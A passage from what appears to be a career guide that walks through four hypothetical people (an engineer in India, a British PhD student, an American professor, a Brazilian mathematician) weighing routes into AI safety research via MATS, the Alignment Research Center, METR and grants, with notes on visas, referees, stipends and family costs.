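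His contacts are the weaker part of his application. His referees would be managers at the payments company, and MATS's mentors ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI. He could improve his chances by contributing to a safety researcher's open-source project in the evenings. If he got into MATS, he would have to quit his job to spend ten or twelve weeks in Berkeley, with no promise of work afterwards. The stipend would buy more in India, so he could save much of it for the job search that followed.

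**A British PhD student** in machine learning, in the second year of a funded doctorate, has the easiest path of the four. She can work for any institute in London without a visa, and a MATS place in the London office would suit her too. Her supervisor is a useful referee, as mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants who had a referee from academic AI research. Her main difficulty is taking time off from the doctorate. She would need her university's permission to pause it, and one MATS alumnus reported that leaving for a few months had slightly strained relations with a supervisor. If she finishes, she can apply for university posts as well as institute ones. If an institute offers her a job before then, she has to decide whether to give up the degree.

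**An American professor** of computer science, tenured at a state university, wants to move into alignment. She needs no visa or further degree, and she has already run projects and supervised people, which is the experience employers most want. She can keep her job, apply for AI Forge or a Schmidt grant, and ask BERI to hire an engineer for her group.

A tenured professor may still be unknown to funders and employers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, and safety employers give little weight to praise from academics they don't know. A summer at a shared office such as Constellation would help, and she is probably free to spend one there because many American academic contracts run for nine months. Leaving for an institute would be a bigger step. METR might pay her much more than the university does, but she would give up tenure for a job that depends on donors.

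A 45-year-old mathematician in Brazil with a doctorate, a permanent university post and two children at school would, on paper, suit the Alignment Research Center, which welcomes mathematicians who have never worked on alignment. The center is a research non-profit that offers visa sponsorship, so it could probably get her an H-1B without the annual selection. But it usually starts people like her with a short visiting post. MATS made offers to about 5% of the people interested in theory, and it offers housing support to fellows but doesn't mention their families. The published figures don't show whether applicants her age do worse than younger ones.

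She could do the work from Brazil instead. The Alignment Project has funded mathematicians and accepts applications from many countries, so a grant could pay for time away from teaching while she keeps her post. But she would rarely meet the researchers whose recommendations lead to jobs. If she took the visiting post in Berkeley while on leave, her chance of being kept on would be between one in three and one in two, by the Center's own estimate. If she were kept on, she would have to decide whether to move her family for a less secure job than the one she has.
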